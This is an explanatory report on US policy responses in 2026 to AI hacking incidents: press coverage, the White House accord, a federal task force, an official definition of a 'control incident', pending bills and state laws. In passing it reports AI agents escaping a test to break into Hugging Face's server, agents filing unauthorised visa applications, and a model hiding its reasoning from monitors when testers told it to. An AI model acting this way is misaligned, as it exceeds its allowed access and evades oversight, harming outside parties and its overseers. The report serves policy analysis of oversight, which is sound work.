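Headlines about Mythos had mostly been about what the model could break into, while those about Astra were more often about what OpenAI was doing to control it. OpenAI gave the August news first to Axios, which published *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security followed three days later with *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These are only a few headlines, and nobody seems to have compared the coverage of the two models systematically.

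OpenAI's choice of message probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic had led with thousands of flaws in widely used software, while OpenAI led with a rating and a list of precautions. A warning about another model that could hack was also less surprising, because readers had been hearing about such models for four months and had just learned that some of OpenAI's had attacked a real company.

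The calmer tone did not make the reporting more critical. Android Central's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, was too reassuring because it presented OpenAI's conclusion as fact. The line underneath, based on the same safety announcement, warned that Astra could hide its reasoning from internal monitors. This was too alarming because it left out that testers had told the model to evade the monitors.

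Some reports also missed the history of OpenAI's framework. Help Net Security listed harmful persuasion among its risk areas, although OpenAI had removed it in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI had mentioned only the original 2023 publication in its August warning, but the company had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. A reporter who had checked that version could have asked OpenAI why the rating came before the update.

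## The White House accord, bills in Congress and state laws

On 29 September 2026 six American technology executives signed an accord with President Trump, promising among other things to keep their AI models from hacking systems they weren't supposed to access. The accord has no legal force. Five days later Trump created a task force that soon turned to how companies should report incidents. Members of Congress proposed many bills, but there was no sign by early December that any had become law. Binding duties for developers came from the states, and California's were already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos.

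### One page and four commitments

The accord is a single page. Each company that signed it agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).
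2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company, who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work and receives the reports.

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies develop AI models.

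Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Reporters mostly made its legal status clear. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* said it was not a new law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded the United States would stick with self-regulation.

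The hacking clause is broad enough to cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it applies during training as well as after release. OpenAI already had an internal safety group and a board committee, so the outside auditor was probably the biggest change for it.

According to Business Standard, the accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they work as designed. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

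A professional auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), called for rules on who may conduct audits and how, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Auditors would profit from such rules, but the worry is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

### Deadlines after two months

The accord came with no published timetable. On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six companies and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

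These dates are the best evidence so far that the accord may lead to action, because anyone can check in January whether OpenAI or Meta has hired an auditor. But more than two months after signing the accord, the companies were still agreeing on when to start, and the White House had announced no penalty for missing a date.

The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies would already have the staff and procedures to comply, which would make a law easier to pass and cheaper to obey. But companies can also use a voluntary agreement to argue that a law is unnecessary.

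### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. On 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders as Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor.

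The Force is an advisory body. According to the Wall Street Journal, its charter requires it to review the risks of AI and the government's existing channels for reporting breaches and hacks, then recommend how agencies could respond better under powers they already have. Its report is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after the Force was created. Trump also wants the Force to keep America ahead in AI, which may conflict with its work on the risks.

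The Force took its first action within a week. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that it was responding to visa applications that Anthropic's agents had filed during tests. The Force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

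The response is unusually easy to trace to the incident, but the legal basis for "must" is unclear. An advisory group can't create a legal duty by announcing one, and it didn't specify the consequences it threatened. Developers still have some reason to take the warning seriously, because Ferguson's commission has enforcement powers and was already investigating AI companies.

The choice of incident is also a little odd, because a disclosure rule matters most for companies that keep quiet. Anthropic had itself reported the visa applications to the government, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

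### A definition of an AI control incident

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force put Michael in charge of designing a channel through which AI developers can tell the government about incidents. On 16 October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten recommended practices for companies that train or test AI agents.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas in an ordinary security incident a computer system is the target. An event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was.

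The GTG-1002 espionage campaign would not count as a control incident, because human attackers directed the model. The definition also excludes cases in which an outsider takes over an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. It therefore separates two problems that need different remedies, since better training might prevent an agent from exceeding its task but would not stop a spy from giving it a task.

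Several of the practices seem to respond to OpenAI's August report. Companies should give agents only the access they need, discard test machines after one use, and route internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and should restart a test only when their leaders are satisfied with an assessment of the risks.

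All ten practices are voluntary. They could still last, because an agreed definition of "incident" lets companies, insurers and legislators count the same events. Without one, a company can truthfully report no incidents by defining the word narrowly.

### From a warning to an offer of relief

By November the Force had moved towards encouraging banks, energy companies and other operators of essential services to report AI-powered attacks. On 12 November its members discussed how to get them to do so without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers' incident reports.

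Reports differ on who would benefit from liability relief. Geller wrote in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force was urging regulators not to punish companies whose defences an AI attack had overwhelmed. A Bloomberg report, which the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk relayed in Arabic, said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and that officials wanted agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, with a possible extension.

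Suppose an AI company's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital through Ledgerline, the invented billing program. Regulators would go easy on the hospital in Geller's version, and might also go easy on the AI company in Bloomberg's. Geller's version is more likely to be right, because he quotes a statement about organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently, and CNA's account also concerns the victims of attacks.

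Forgiving fines for victims could bring in more reports, because a hospital that fears a fine may hide a break-in. But a hospital that expects forgiveness has less reason to spend money on patching. The relief would work better if it depended on the hospital having installed important patches within a reasonable time.

The Force was encouraging companies to share information shortly before a law that protects such sharing, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire in December. The act protects companies from claims under wiretapping and surveillance rules when they monitor their networks and exchange warnings.

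The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It places no new duties on developers. It could weaken the rules that bind them now, because it absorbs the work of a unit that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in court.

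### The FRONTIER Act

The most complete federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act in early June, which Khan (2026) mentions in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the bill to 23 July. The law firm Crowell & Moring dates it to June, perhaps because the draft circulated then.

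The bill's duties, which grow with the size of the developer, include publishing basic facts about each model, keeping a risk management plan, submitting to independent audits and reporting incidents. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover developing a model and using it within the company, as well as selling it.

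A law about public releases would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test. An emergency order probably would not have stopped the attack either, because the damage was serious but hardly catastrophic and nobody in government knew about the attack while it was happening.

The bill was drafted before the break-in, but the incident affected what legislators wanted from it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, asked for new language on keeping models contained and for a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. There is no sign that the vote took place.

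By November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. It would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, whereas the original aimed for uniform national standards in place of differing state rules.

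The redraft gives the states more protection, but Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. A developer that operates everywhere has good reason to want one set of rules, and Republicans may not support a bill that lets California add more. Supporters of the state laws have an equally good reason to resist a uniform federal standard, because it could replace duties already in force with weaker ones.

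Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. The FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors and two competing versions, seems likely to lapse.

### A mandatory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require much of what Trump's June order left voluntary.

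A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would also hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA.

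According to MeriTalk, a developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. The deadline protects companies from an endless review, but a dangerous model could be released because a short-staffed agency ran out of time.

The main practical objection is that a 60-day review would last longer than the typical gap between a leading developer's major releases. Gottheimer argues that the work can't be left to private testers because they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

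He announced the bill on 18 September, after the Hugging Face disclosures, but it would do little about that kind of accident because its review takes place before release, and agents can escape during training or testing months earlier. The bill addresses the concern that Mythos raised in April about what attackers would do with a new model once they could use it. It went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on intelligence, and there is no sign that either has voted on it.

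### Four bills for the Homeland Security Department

In May, Anthropic demonstrated Mythos to members of the House Homeland Security Committee, and in June the committee's cybersecurity panel heard from Google's threat researchers, the Frontier Model Forum and others. House Republicans later introduced four bills, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting. The demonstration makes it plausible that Mythos influenced the bills, but doesn't prove that it did.

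The ROOT CAUSE Act, the bill most relevant to the summer's accidents, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI, and recommend how to prevent them. A majority of the board would have to vote to open a case. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings could not make a company liable.

Those limits could help the investigators, because engineers may speak more openly to a board that can't punish their employer. But a weak board might have trouble getting internal records from a reluctant company, and METR's experience at OpenAI showed how much depends on what the company lets outsiders see.

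The AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help agencies see which AI agents they run on civilian federal networks, limit each agent's access, watch its actions and shut it down if necessary. The BRIDGE AI Act would set up a trial programme to bring specialists from universities, companies and national laboratories into CISA. The SECURE IT Act would write into law the Homeland Security Department's existing responsibility for the information technology sector.

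The four bills would give the government better means to defend itself and learn from failures, but none would require an AI company to test a model or fix a safeguard. Lack of staff is a common reason such programmes fail, and a separate Senate spending proposal may help more with that than the bills. The proposal, published on 12 November, recommends about $2.68 billion for CISA, $77 million more than the year before. More than $60 million would go to hiring for critical positions, and at least $5 million to AI-enabled security testing.

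### Pentagon contracts and the annual defence bill

A fifth proposal, from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would apply to AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would also have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that it is serious. Every 90 days, they would have to confirm that what they had told the Pentagon was still accurate, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

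The required reports would cover a model's unprompted actions and past evasions of its safeguards, which are similar to what went wrong at OpenAI. It is less clear whether the bill would apply to Anthropic, which the Pentagon left out of its new agreements in May.

Legislators often attach such proposals to the annual defence bill, because Congress nearly always passes it. In November, however, the AI provisions they wanted to add to the 2027 bill concerned exports of advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues write that a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent had given those provisions new momentum, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported chip restrictions. There was no sign of provisions for testing models, containing them or reporting their hacks. Chip controls don't make American tests safer or help hospitals install patches,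 though they may slow the development of Chinese models.

Other bills are broader but further from passing. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them, and Trahan has a similar bill. Another, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which some current models have shown.

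### What the exit polls asked

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor".

The question combined AI with data centres, so neither figure measures concern about hacking. Voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity prices would have given the same answer as those frightened by the Hugging Face break-in. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that concern about local buildings and power bills explains a good part of the result. A useful poll would ask about AI-powered attacks separately and compare concern about them with concern about jobs, prices and other issues.

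Legislators may act on the result anyway. More than two dozen House members from both parties have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on what to do. Democrats have also promised to investigate how AI companies disclose such incidents. From January they will control the committees and their subpoena power, but Trump can veto their bills.

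### State laws that came before Mythos

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and protecting their models against theft. Under the law, these risks include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

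Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of California's reporting duty. State officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is probably because most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and an agent can take control of another company's server without causing any of those. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, GovAI adds, but EU rules, like California's, don't require an independent investigation.

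A high threshold has some justification, because if every misbehaving test agent led to a report, officials might overlook the important ones, much as open-source maintainers can miss a real flaw among false alarms. But an industry learns from near misses before somebody gets hurt. California could keep the duty to report grave incidents within 15 days and accept shorter, periodic reports of smaller ones, using a definition like NIST's.

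New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's admission in July, because the delay was in noticing the break-in rather than reporting it.

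California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, so neither Mythos nor the summer incidents could have prompted them. There is no sign that either state has since lowered its threshold to cover a case like Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California law, won a seat in Congress in November and wants federal safety standards with independent checks and fines.

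### Status in early December 2026

| Status | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| In force | California's SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish risk plans and report the gravest incidents |
| In force | CISA's June patching directive | Binds civilian federal agencies only |
| In force, due to expire in December | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Protects companies that share warnings about attacks |
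| Enacted, starts 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Voluntary | Model testing under the June executive order | Gives the government up to 30 days with a model |
| Voluntary | White House accord | Auditors due by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January |
| Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Define control incidents and recommend precautions |
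| Demanded, with no stated penalty | Super Intelligence Force's call for immediate disclosure | Reporting process still in preparation |
| Proposed | FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders |
| Proposed | American AI Security Act | NSA review before release |
| Proposed | Four House Homeland Security bills | Investigations board, controls on federal AI agents, specialists for CISA and a legal basis for an existing role |
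| Proposed | Banks–Gillibrand bill | Incident reports from large Pentagon AI contractors |
| Proposed | Senate funding plan for CISA | About $77 million more than the year before |
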